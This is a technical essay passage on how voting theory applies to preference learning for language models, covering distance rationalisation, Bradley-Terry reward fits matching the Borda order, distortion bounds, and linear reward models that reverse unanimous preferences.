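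For the nine raters, making a the Condorcet winner by two deletions costs 2 − 1/84, or about 1.9881. The four deletions for b cost about 1.9884 and the six for c about 1.9886, while adding even one rater would cost more, about 1.9902. The options are in the right order, so Young's rule does have a true distance. But the numbers have no natural meaning, and the only reason to measure distance from consensus this way is to obtain Young's rule. Hadjibeyli and Wilson avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that distances be symmetric, which lets them count deletions instead.

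### Nearly every rule has a distance

Almost every voting rule is a nearest-consensus rule for some distance, including any rule that elects the consensus winner on every profile in a standard consensus class. Lerer and Nitzan proved this in 1985, as did Campbell and Nitzan in 1986. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko later rediscovered the result and acknowledge the earlier proofs in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules* (2015).

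The proof applies even to a deliberately bad rule, such as one that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise always elects c. Let the distance between two different profiles be 1 if one of them has a Condorcet winner and the rule elects that same option in the other, and 2 otherwise. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, because any two steps between different profiles add up to at least 2. The rule elects c in the nine-rater profile, so every profile in which c is the Condorcet winner is at distance 1 from it, and every other consensus profile is at distance 2. Option c is therefore the nearest to consensus under this distance, although it is the farthest by all four of the earlier counts.

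*Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) points out that the same trick works for ballots on which voters mark acceptable options. Hadjibeyli and Wilson observe that if the consensus class is also a free choice, even a rule that always elects the same option, whatever the voters submit, has a rationalisation. Such a rule ignores the raters, so the existence of a rationalisation can't be evidence that they share a ranking.

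A more natural distance doesn't change this, because the distance is part of the rule and is fixed before any rater submits a ranking. Dodgson's rule finds a nearest consensus whether nine rankings come from careful experts, from people with opposed interests, or from random draws. Evidence that the raters share a ranking has to come from the rankings themselves, for example from whether small departures from the supposed consensus are more common than large ones.

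### Distances that add up over raters

Defenders of the approach accept the triviality result and restrict which distances are allowed. Elkind and colleagues propose votewise distances, which measure how far each rater's ranking has to move and then combine these amounts in a uniform way, usually by adding them. The artificial distance in the proof is not votewise, since it depends on who wins under the rule rather than on how far any individual ranking has moved.

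The restriction excludes some voting rules. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, cannot be defined by a votewise distance to either form of unanimity if that distance treats all raters and options alike and grows as individual rankings move farther apart. No distance of any kind to the Condorcet class can define it, because it sometimes rejects a Condorcet winner. The restriction also makes rationalisations informative. For instance, if the class is agreement on first place, the distances that add over raters and treat all options alike produce exactly the scoring rules, which award points for each position in a ranking.

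But it may also exclude some reasonable rules. Dodgson's rule and the voter replacement rule both add up changes to individual rankings, so they qualify. Young's rule and maximin, however, compare profiles with different numbers of raters. The paper identifies no votewise distance for either, describes one as unlikely for Young's rule, and concludes that the set of acceptable distances should probably be wider. That seems right, since the number of raters who would have to be left out is at least as clear a measure as the number of swaps needed.

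Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2010) show in *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules* that a votewise distance also yields an error model when the consensus class is strong unanimity and the distance is a sum over raters that treats all options alike. If d(v, u) is the distance between a rater's ranking v and a possible true ranking u, the model gives the probability of reporting v when u is true as c·e^(−d(v, u)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. As in Condorcet's model, the most likely true ranking is then the one with the smallest total distance from the raters' rankings, and repeating it for every rater gives the nearest unanimous profile. If d is the number of swaps multiplied by ln(1/φ), this is the Mallows model behind Kemeny's rule.

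Strong unanimity is essential here because a unanimous profile repeats one ranking, which can serve as the truth that every rater tried to report. In a profile that only has a Condorcet winner, raters may hold many different rankings, so there is no single ranking to measure their errors against.

Conversely, the negative logarithms of an error model's probabilities need not form a distance. For example, it might be easier to mistake one ranking for another than the reverse. Borda's rule has an error model and a votewise distance to agreement on first place, but the 2010 paper proves that, for three options, no distance of the required kind connects it with strong unanimity. Of the four rules the paper examines, only Kemeny's has one function that serves as both its distance and its error model.

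Even when a distance yields a valid error model, the model may be hard to believe. Plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, has a distance to strong unanimity that is summed over raters. With three options, the distance from abc is 1 to bca and 2 to bac. If abc is the true order, the model therefore implies that raters are more likely to drop the best option to last place than to swap it with the second best, but few people make mistakes like that.

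None of the four Condorcet-consistent rules is a maximum-likelihood estimator of the best option under any model with independent, identically distributed errors. The same two groups of 11 and 16 raters that showed this for the top of the Kemeny ranking show it here. Whether the edits are swaps, deletions, additions or replacements, *a* needs the fewest to become the Condorcet winner in each group, so all four rules choose *a*. When the groups are pooled, *b* is the Condorcet winner and all four rules switch to *b*, which no maximum-likelihood estimate could do. Someone who uses one of these rules can defend it as a compromise based on a stated view of which edits count as small, but cannot claim that it finds the option most likely to be best.

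## A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to raters who disagree

Developers of language models seldom use these voting rules. Most fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score instead of a rank, so that some pairs can be harder to judge than others. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses from college sports to wine tasting. In chess it is fairly natural to assume that each player has a single strength, but in a reward model the "players" are responses, and the results come from raters who may want different things.

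### What a 60 to 40 split means

The model gives each option i a positive strength πᵢ, and the chance that a rater prefers i to j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). If an option's score sᵢ is the natural logarithm of its strength, this chance equals 1/(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), the logistic function of the difference in scores. A difference of 0.41 gives a 60 percent chance, 1.10 gives 75 percent, and 2.94 gives 95 percent. Adding the same number to every score does not change any of these chances.

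In Condorcet's model, the probability p that a rater picks the better option is the same for every pair, so a large group of raters who split 60 to 40 on one pair should also split about 60 to 40 over the best option and the worst. In the Bradley-Terry model, the split depends on how far apart the two options are in quality, so the same raters could split 60 to 40 on two close options and 95 to 5 on another pair. If raters prefer a to b and b to c by 60 to 40, Condorcet's model predicts 60 to 40 for a over c, while Bradley-Terry adds the two score differences and predicts 69 to 31.

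Both are error models in which the 40 dissenters misjudged a true order. Bradley-Terry also can't fully separate the quality of the answers from the reliability of the raters, because more careful raters would increase all the score differences. Careful raters judging similar answers can produce the same scores as careless raters judging very different ones.

### Fitting the five raters

Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. As option a's score increases, the log-likelihood rises at a rate of 1 − p for each comparison a wins and falls at a rate of p for each one it loses, where p is the model's probability that a wins that comparison. At the best fit, these effects cancel for every option, so its observed number of wins equals the sum of its predicted probabilities of winning, a result that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in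 the Bradley-Terry model* credits to Fienberg (1979).

Suppose the five raters each judge all three pairs, where three raters rank the options abc and two rank them bca. Option a then has 6 wins, b has 7 and c has 2. With c's score set to 0, the fitted scores are 1.55 for b and 1.24 for a.

| Pair | Share of raters who prefer the first | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
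| b over c | 100% | 82% |

The fitted chances of a beating b and of a beating c add up to 1.2, which over five raters gives a's 6 wins. But the model predicts the wrong majority between a and b. All three fitted chances are off by the same amount, about 18 percentage points, because each option's total must match its wins. If the model underestimates a's chance against b, it must overestimate a's chance against c by the same amount, and the same holds for the other options. The raters choose a over b, b over c and c over a more often than the model predicts. The misfit is therefore a cycle, which scores cannot express, even though the majority preferences form no cycle.

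The fit uses only two facts from the labels, which are how often each pair was judged and how many times each option won. Hamilton and colleagues credit Bühlmann and Huber (1963) with the result that a model of this kind must be Bradley-Terry if the win totals are to carry all the information about the scores. *To stay discovered* (2018) gives another way to see this. Of the many tables of win rates with the same totals, the Bradley-Terry table has the maximum entropy, meaning that its probabilities are as close to 50-50 as the totals allow.

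Different groups of raters can therefore produce the same reward. Suppose five other raters submit bac, bac, abc, bca and acb. Option a again has 6 wins, b has 7 and c has 2, so the fitted scores are identical. These five look like people making small mistakes around the order bac, and most of them prefer b to a, whereas in the original example nobody submits bac and the majority prefers a to b. A developer who keeps only the fitted scores can't tell which group supplied the labels.

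With only 15 labels, the evidence for putting b above a is also very weak, even if the model is correct. The best-fitting scores make the labels about 8 percent more probable than the best-fitting scores that tie a and b. With 5,000 raters in the same proportions, that small advantage would compound into near certainty that b has the higher score, even though 3,000 of them preferred a.

### The fitted order is the Borda order

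The five-rater fit ranks the options bac, as their Borda scores do. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the two rankings always match if labels are unlimited, raters compare all pairs equally often, and each option can take any score. The theorem covers any "hidden context", their term for information that affects a label but that the reward model never receives. Examples include the rater's identity and mood, the date, and the labeling instructions.

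The main idea of the proof is to compare options by their average predicted chance of winning. If b has a higher fitted score than a, the model gives b a better chance than a against every third option, and a more than even chance against a itself, so b's average is higher. The best fit makes each option's average predicted chance equal to its average observed win rate, which is its Borda score, so b's Borda score must also be higher. Developers sometimes add a small penalty for large scores to keep the fit stable, and this doesn't change the order.

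The theorem makes no assumption about errors or a true ranking, so the fit returns the Borda order even when the raters want different things. That order is the true ranking if the raters share one and err in the way the model assumes, but the output doesn't show whether they do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues cite *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), in which Rajkumar and Agarwal prove that a version of the Borda count and the Bradley-Terry fit both converge to an optimal order under a "low-noise" condition. This condition is strictly weaker than the Bradley-Terry model. Roughly, it requires that any option that beats another by majority also has the higher average win rate. The five raters violate it, since a beats b by majority but b wins more often on average. The later theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues describes what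 the Bradley-Terry fit returns when there may be no correct order to recover.

The condition that each option can take any score also matters. Real reward models compute scores from the text of a response, and models restricted to linear scores can contradict a unanimous preference.

### Changing the comparisons changes the winner

Now suppose the five raters never compare b with c. Option a beats each of the others by 3 to 2, and the model fits these ten labels exactly with a score of 0.41 for a and 0 for both b and c. So a comes first, and b and c are tied, although all five raters prefer b to c. The raters' preferences are the same as before, but b no longer has the five wins over c that offset its narrow loss to a.

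Item a can lead b even if some comparisons of b with c remain. The scores of a and b are equal if raters judge b against c one third as often as they judge each of the other pairs. Below that rate a leads, and above it b leads.

A similar change could happen unintentionally. Developers often collect labels on responses that the current language model generates. Suppose c is a type of poor answer that the model produces less often as it improves. Comparisons of a with c and of b with c then become rarer. Once each is less than half as common as comparisons between a and b, the reward model scores a above b instead of b above a. New labels from the same people could therefore reverse the order of two good answers because a third, worse answer appears less often.

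Leaving out the comparisons between a and c causes a different problem. Option c then has no wins, so the likelihood keeps rising as c's score falls, and no finite score is best. Hamilton and colleagues give Ford's (1957) general condition for finite best scores, which is that however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. With few labels per pair, real data can easily fail this condition.

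### When scores can represent the win rates

How much the choice of pairs matters depends on whether any set of scores can reproduce the win rates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the condition for this, which is that each response can be assigned a positive number such that the odds of preferring one response to another equal the ratio of their numbers.

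One can check this without finding the scores. If Bradley-Terry scores reproduce the win rates, the product of the win rates around any loop of three options is the same in both directions. For the five raters, a over b, b over c and c over a give 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24. In the other direction, a over c, c over b and b over a give 0.6 × 0 × 0.4 = 0. The products differ, so no scores can reproduce these win rates.

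The zero makes this example extreme, but adding random errors doesn't make the two products equal. If each rater independently gave the wrong label one time in ten, the win rates would be 58 percent for a over b, 58 percent for a over c and 90 percent for b over c, and the first product would be nine times the second.

Failing the condition refutes only the pattern of errors that Bradley-Terry assumes, so it doesn't prove that raters have different preferences. Condorcet's model has a true ranking and also fails the condition, since at p = 0.6 the products are 0.144 and 0.096.

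Win rates can also meet the condition when raters don't share a ranking. Suppose twelve raters hold firm views and never err. Three rank the options abc, three acb, two bac, two cab, one bca and one cba. Two thirds of them prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c, and half prefer b to c. Both products are 1/9, and the model fits perfectly with a strength of 2 for a and 1 for each of the others. The raters hold all six possible rankings, yet their win rates look exactly like noisy reports of a single set of scores, so a good Bradley-Terry fit is no evidence that raters share one ranking.

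Pukdee and colleagues also connect the condition with how developers construct the data. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate distributions, scores can represent the win rates. Each response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as a preferred response to how often it appears as a rejected one. A developer could do this by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. Producing the preferred response by editing the rejected one breaks the independence, and they treat this as a warning sign that the model may be wrong. With independent draws, though, the model fits well because of how the developer built the pairs, so the good fit isn't evidence of whether people would agree with the labels.

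### A projection weighted by the comparisons

When no scores reproduce the win rates, the fit returns the closest win rates that scores can represent, which statisticians call a projection. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the mismatch on each pair. The mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and the weight is how often the pair appears in the data.

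This explains why the winner changed when the five raters stopped comparing b with c. The sampling of pairs has so much influence because no set of scores can represent all the raters' win rates. With equal weights, the fit has a large error on a over b because this reduces the error on b over c. With no weight on b over c, it can match the other two pairs exactly. If scores could represent all the win rates, the fit could match every pair, and the weights would make no difference as long as the comparisons linked all the options.

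Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data with 16 items. They created two sets of win rates with the same projection, one that follows Bradley-Terry and one that doesn't. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 in the first case and from 0.25 to 0.07 in the second. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first case, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second. More data brought the fit closer to the projection in both cases, but in the second the projection described the preferences poorly. The researchers constructed this misfit, so the test confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how large the problem is in real preference data.

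### Borda order and average utility

The Borda order depends on how often raters prefer an option, not on how strongly they prefer it. Many people would rather choose the option with the highest average utility, the average of how much each person values it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid for low-income students. If the information slightly annoys 80 of 100 users, lowering their utility by 1 each, and raises the utility of the other 20 by 50 each, including it raises average utility by 9.2. But 80 percent of the labels favor leaving it out, and the fitted reward is higher for answers without it.

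Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, Borda and average utility give the same order if individual deviations from each option's average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Ordinary noise in judgment might come close to meeting these assumptions, but disagreement over the Pell Grant information does not, because users differ far more about it than about most other content.

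The two orders can conflict even when every majority agrees with average utility. Suppose, for example, that the three abc raters value a at 1, b at 0.1 and c at 0, and the two bca raters value b at 1, c at 0.9 and a at 0.8. The average utilities are 0.92 for a, 0.46 for b and 0.36 for c, which gives the same order as the majorities, abc. The Bradley-Terry fit still puts b first.

If the abc raters instead value b at 0.9 and the bca raters value a at 0, b should rank first, because its average is 0.94 and a's is 0.6. The labels are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the labels can be right in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this limit for every deterministic method, even with unlimited labels.

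They also show how the Borda score handles strength of preference. An option's Borda score is the share of options that a rater values less, averaged over raters. It is something like a percentile, so it limits how much any one strong preference can count. In their simulation, options are numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number, while an option above 0.8 is worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. Option 0.9 has a higher average utility than option 0.7 (0.9 versus 0.7) but a lower Borda score (about 0.5 versus 0.8). The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores. To detect such cases, they propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each response.

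### How much average utility the fit can lose

These examples assume that raters report their preferences without error. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study raters who each follow their own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1. The parameter β sets how strongly differences in utility affect choice. At β = 5, a rater who values one option at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99 percent of the time, but a rater whose values differ by 0.1 chooses the better option 62 percent of the time. The labels therefore carry some information about the intensity of preferences, because raters choose more consistently when they care more.

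Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's choice. A method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half the possible average utility. If there are many options and each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

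The limit exists because a choice probability can't exceed 1, however strong the preference. Suppose about 20 percent of users value x at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80 percent value x at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At β = 5, the exact shares can be set so that every pair splits 50 to 50. The average utility of x is about 0.2, roughly 2.5 times that of any other option, but x can't be told apart from the rest using the labels. The first group chooses x almost every time, but the second group is larger and chooses x less than half the time, which is enough to offset this.

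The worst-case distortion of Borda, and so of a Bradley-Terry reward optimized without limit, is at most the square of that bound, or about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, it is at least about β, twice the best possible. A voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves the best possible distortion. It chooses a random mixture of options that no other mixture beats by majority on average. It always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, so it would choose a for the five raters.

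The result for Borda is better than older theory suggested. If raters never err and their labels don't reflect how strong their preferences are, Borda and all Condorcet-consistent rules have infinite distortion. But developers usually also limit how far training may move a language model from its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues show that this limit can make the loss grow exponentially with β.

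The example has three options, x, y and z. Most users like z best and x a little, and a tiny minority likes only y. Nearly all comparisons involving x or y are against z, and because of the minority, y wins slightly more often than x does, so y gets a higher score than x. The starting model almost never produces z, and the limit prevents training from changing that. Training can therefore only shift probability between x and y, and it favors y, which almost nobody wants. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the loss can be unbounded even for a fixed β.

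This is a worst case, and it requires the compared responses to be very different from those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the two sets of responses come from the same distribution, which is arguably closer to practice when developers collect labels on their own model's outputs. They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its ranking may depend partly on how often each model is shown, as well as on what users prefer.

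Asking the same person more than once can recover some of the missing information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repeated comparisons needed per user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options. Averaging standard estimates for each user needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions, but methods that correct the estimates' bias reach the logarithmic rate. Most datasets are far from suitable for this approach. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes need not repeat a comparison.

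The method also assumes that repeated answers are independent and that consistency reflects how much a person cares. Neither assumption seems safe, because people may remember what they chose before, and someone can notice a spelling mistake every time without thinking it very important. So even the average utility these methods recover depends partly on the model's assumptions.

### Borda as a compromise

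Someone who doubts that the raters share a true ranking can still defend putting b first. A randomly chosen rater has a 70 percent chance of preferring b to a randomly chosen alternative, against 60 percent for a. These percentages describe what the raters want, even if none of them has made a mistake. A developer who must give everyone the same model could also reasonably prefer b because, unlike a, it is nobody's last choice.

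Giving strong preferences limited weight can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", although the Pell Grant example shows the harm of ignoring them. If Gölz and colleagues' assumptions hold and nothing restricts training, the distortion bound means that the Borda choice can't be arbitrarily bad for average utility. These seem good reasons to accept a Borda order when the alternatives are a fair sample of what the model might produce, but they don't justify reading the fitted 42 percent as the share of people who prefer a to b.

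The defence is weaker if raters know how developers will use their labels. If two of the three abc raters reported acb instead, b would have only 5 wins and a would come first with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count creates this incentive to misreport and that reward models inherit it. Paid raters who never learn how developers use their labels have little reason to misreport, but users who want to change a chatbot's behavior might.

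## Linear reward models that overrule a unanimous preference

If raters compare all pairs equally often, an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit never reverses a unanimous preference, because it ranks responses by Borda score, and a response that every rater prefers to another always has the higher score. But it has no score for a response that nobody compared, and the language model in training keeps producing new ones. A reward model must therefore compute scores from a response's content, which limits the combinations of scores it can give.

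### Raters and rewards as weighted sums

Ge and colleagues study a simple version of this limit, which they call linear social choice. They represent each response as a list of numbers, its features, and its reward is a weighted sum of those features. For example, with weights of 0.25 and 1, a response with features (2, 1) has a reward of 0.25 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1.5. Each rater also has their own weights and ranks the responses by the resulting sums, without error. The raters disagree only because their weights differ, so this is a model of heterogeneous preferences.

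A feature can be a named quality, such as accuracy or politeness, or just one of the hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from a text and that the reward model's extra layer combines into a score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes linear utilities as a standard assumption in theoretical work on learning from human feedback.

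Ge and colleagues apply two tests to any method that turns the raters' rankings into a linear reward. Pareto optimality requires the reward to rank one response above another if every rater does. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking, and some linear reward can produce that ranking, the method returns it.

If the features of a, b and c don't lie on a straight line, a linear reward can give them any scores, so the Bradley-Terry fit to the five-rater example (three abc, two bca) returns bac. This ranking already fails the majority test, because the majorities give abc, but it passes the Pareto test, because it keeps the unanimous preference for b over c.

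The majority test doesn't apply when no linear reward can produce the majority ranking, which can happen even if every rater's own ranking comes from a linear reward. Ge and colleagues describe seven responses with three features each. Six of them have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1, and the seventh has features (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Three raters each put a different response first and the seventh second, so the seventh is a Condorcet winner, beating every other response by at least 2 to 1. No linear reward can put it first, because its reward is a quarter of the sum of the three weights. That is always less than the largest absolute value among the weights, and one of the other six responses has a reward equal to that value.

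### How a fit reverses a unanimous preference

The main theorem is that a linear reward fitted with any of the usual convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry, hinge and exponential losses, can fail both tests. A loss is the penalty for a reward that contradicts a label, and a convex loss grows at least in proportion to the size of the contradiction.

The proof begins with three responses, a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). A majority of the raters rank them abc and the rest cba. Suppose the majority is two thirds. The raters then split two to one on every pair, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are evenly spaced, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The first feature is also evenly spaced across the three responses, so the fit gives it a weight of 0.47 and gives the second feature no weight.

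The example also includes a slightly altered copy of each response. The copies a′ and b′ have a little less of the first feature, and c′ has a little less of the first and a little more of the second. The majority group weights the two features 0.25 and 1, so it cares mostly about the second and prefers c′ to c. The other group weights them −1 and 0, so it dislikes the first feature and also prefers c′. The table shows the result for one choice of distances.

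| Response | Features | Rank in the larger group | Rank in the smaller group | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| c | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |

All the raters prefer c′ to c, but the reward model gives c the higher reward. The model also fails the majority test, because the larger group's ranking is linear and agrees with the majority on every pair.

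Adding the copies barely changes the fitted weights. Each comparison among a, b and c now appears four times in nearly identical form, so these comparisons favor almost the same weights as before. Comparing a response with its own copy has little influence on the fit, because their features are so similar that changing the weights hardly changes the difference in reward. The fitted weights are about 0.42 and 0.09, but c′ would get the higher reward only if the second weight were more than twice the first.

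Some rewards respect the unanimous preference between c′ and c, including the one given by the larger group's own weights. The best of these has a loss only about 0.3 percent higher than that of the fitted reward, so the training objective barely separates it from the fitted reward, which reverses the raters' only point of agreement. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not change this result.

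The published proof mistakenly gives the majority group weights of (1, 1), which would put c′ below c. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) say in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that this slip can be corrected. The weights of 0.25 and 1 used above avoid it.

### Majorities do not identify unanimous pairs

A possible repair is to penalize the reward model only for disagreeing with the majority on a pair, regardless of the majority's size. Ge and colleagues prove that this rule passes the majority test. But it fails the Pareto test, as does every other rule that uses only the direction of each majority and must return a linear ranking.

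The proof uses five raters and nine responses. One response, c*, beats each of the others by majority but can't come first under any linear reward, so the rule must rank some other response above it. For any such response, there is a set of five rankings with the same majorities in which all five raters prefer c*. A rule that uses only majorities treats a 3 to 2 preference the same as a 5 to 0 preference, so it still ranks that response above c*. Without the linear restriction, the rule could put c* first.

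Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the raters' votes, so it takes account of the size of each majority as well as its direction. It too can reverse a unanimous preference if it may choose only among rankings that a linear reward model can produce. That restriction sometimes forces a choice between reversing one unanimous pair and reversing several contested ones, and reversing the unanimous pair can create fewer disagreements.

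Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which treats unanimous preferences as fixed. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward can put there while respecting the places already filled and all the unanimous preferences. In the six-response example, the scores are 5 for a, 4 for a′, 3 for b, 2 for b′, 1 for c′ and 0 for c, and the rule returns that order.

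The rule passes both tests and needs only the majority directions and the unanimous pairs, which a developer could estimate from samples. However, it requires at least one linear reward consistent with every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that each rater's ranking is linear. The rule also determines only the order of the compared responses. Many sets of weights give that order but can rank new responses differently, even though the reason for using features was to handle new responses.

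Passing the majority test also has a drawback if the raters really want different things. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that when there are two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the result can jump from one group's view to the other's as a group's share crosses one half. Many people would prefer something in between. Reversing a preference that both groups share is much harder to defend than failing the majority test.

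### Richer models and different comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method and ask whether a better model or better data would fix the Pareto violation. Their "voters" are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than people. A response could then receive a higher reward than another that is more helpful and less toxic. They think the Pareto test matters more for principles than for raters, because one response in a pair will often be better on every one of a few principles, but a large group of raters will rarely all prefer the same response.

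They attribute the violation to a limit on the size of the weights. When raters disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward is heavily penalized on one side's labels or the other's, so disagreement keeps the weights small. With small weights, the fit has to favor the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which are common ones or ones between responses with very different features. The comparison between c′ and c is uncommon and its two responses have similar features, so ranking them correctly does little to reduce the loss.

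The same thing can happen with a single rater if the weights have an explicit budget. Suppose the features are (1, 0) for a, (0, 0) for b and (−0.1, 0.1) for c, and a rater with weights of 0.5 and 1 ranks them a, c, b from best to worst. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that best separates a from b and c. The fitted reward then places c below b, although the rater prefers c.

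Giving the reward model more flexibility doesn't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a reward model can still fail the Pareto test if it is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features. They choose responses for which a linear function already gives the best possible scores, and include so many that no other polynomial of that degree gives the same scores. The fitted polynomial is therefore that linear function, which reverses a unanimous preference. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded weights.

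These counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. The polynomial construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For any given set of compared responses, a sufficiently flexible model can give each response its own score and so return the Borda order. That protects unanimous preferences among the responses raters compared, but not among new ones the model scores later.

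Changing the data is more promising. In each comparison, the difference between the two feature lists has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward passes the Pareto test if these differences cover every direction evenly and all have the same length, and at least two voters have different directions. The guarantee extends to pairs that nobody compared, but the reward can still fail the majority test.

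Equalizing the lengths is easy, because a developer can rescale each difference before computing the loss. Rescaling alone is enough in the six-response example. The fitted weights become about 0.27 and 1.14, c′ rises above c, and the whole ranking matches the majority's. Covering all directions evenly is much harder when there are hundreds of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy don't yet know how many comparisons that requires. Their guarantee needs both conditions, and they show that covering the directions evenly can fail if the lengths differ.

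### The cost of imposing the tests

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that the raters' rankings are linear and measure how far a linear reward is from passing the tests. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each response's reward and find the smallest total slack needed to satisfy all unanimous and majority preferences. If the majorities form cycles, they leave out some majority preferences but keep all unanimous ones.

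For example, suppose three responses have a single feature, with values 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. From best to worst, a linear reward can only rank them abc or cba, but suppose the raters want bca. A weight of 1 gives rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and adding 1.001 to b's reward then produces the order the raters want.

Each preference the reward should satisfy gives a difference vector, the features of the preferred response minus those of the less preferred one. If some nonnegative weights, not all zero, make the weighted sum of these vectors zero, then every linear reward gets at least one pair wrong or tied, so some slack is unavoidable. Otherwise, some linear reward satisfies every preference. When the features are in general position, meaning roughly that they have no special alignment, such weights exist only if there are at least two more responses than features.

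However, the total slack is hard to interpret because it depends on how large a gap the researchers require between two rewards. A large enough gap makes slack necessary even where a linear reward passes both tests. Slack is also specific to particular responses, so it can't help score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each pair that the linear part gets wrong, and judge the method by the linear part alone.

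They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 questions, with 768 features per statement.

| Share of pairs reversed | Bradley-Terry fit | Fit with penalized violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority pairs | 22.71% | 1.72% |
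| All pairs | 17.51% | 1.39% |

So a linear Bradley-Terry fit does reverse some unanimous preferences on real data. The size of the improvement is less certain because the paper describes no test on held-out comparisons. With 768 weights for 2,000 statements, a method can fit much of the data without learning a pattern that generalizes. The Bradley-Terry optimization also stopped after at most 100 steps and kept every weight between −1 and 1, which may have added to its errors.

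When the researchers reduced the number of features, the Bradley-Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the new method in five of eight runs, but it always reversed more of the other majority pairs. This is probably because the Bradley-Terry loss penalizes reversing a 5 to 0 preference more than reversing a 3 to 2 preference, while the new method treats them alike. Someone who cares mainly about unanimous preferences might reasonably prefer the Bradley-Terry fit with fewer features.

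### From fixed features to neural reward models

A neural reward model whose last step is a weighted sum is linear in the features that enter that step. But training usually changes those features too, so the model could learn to separate c′ from c instead of reversing their order. None of the counterexamples allow the features to change. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but haven't proved, that their result extends to deep networks on fixed features and to transformers of fixed size. For current reward models, the theorems show a way that training can fail, but not how often it does.

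Learning better features also has limits. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows the true share of raters behind each preference. They split the model's excess loss into a part caused by features that make different responses look alike and a part caused by preferences that no scores can represent.

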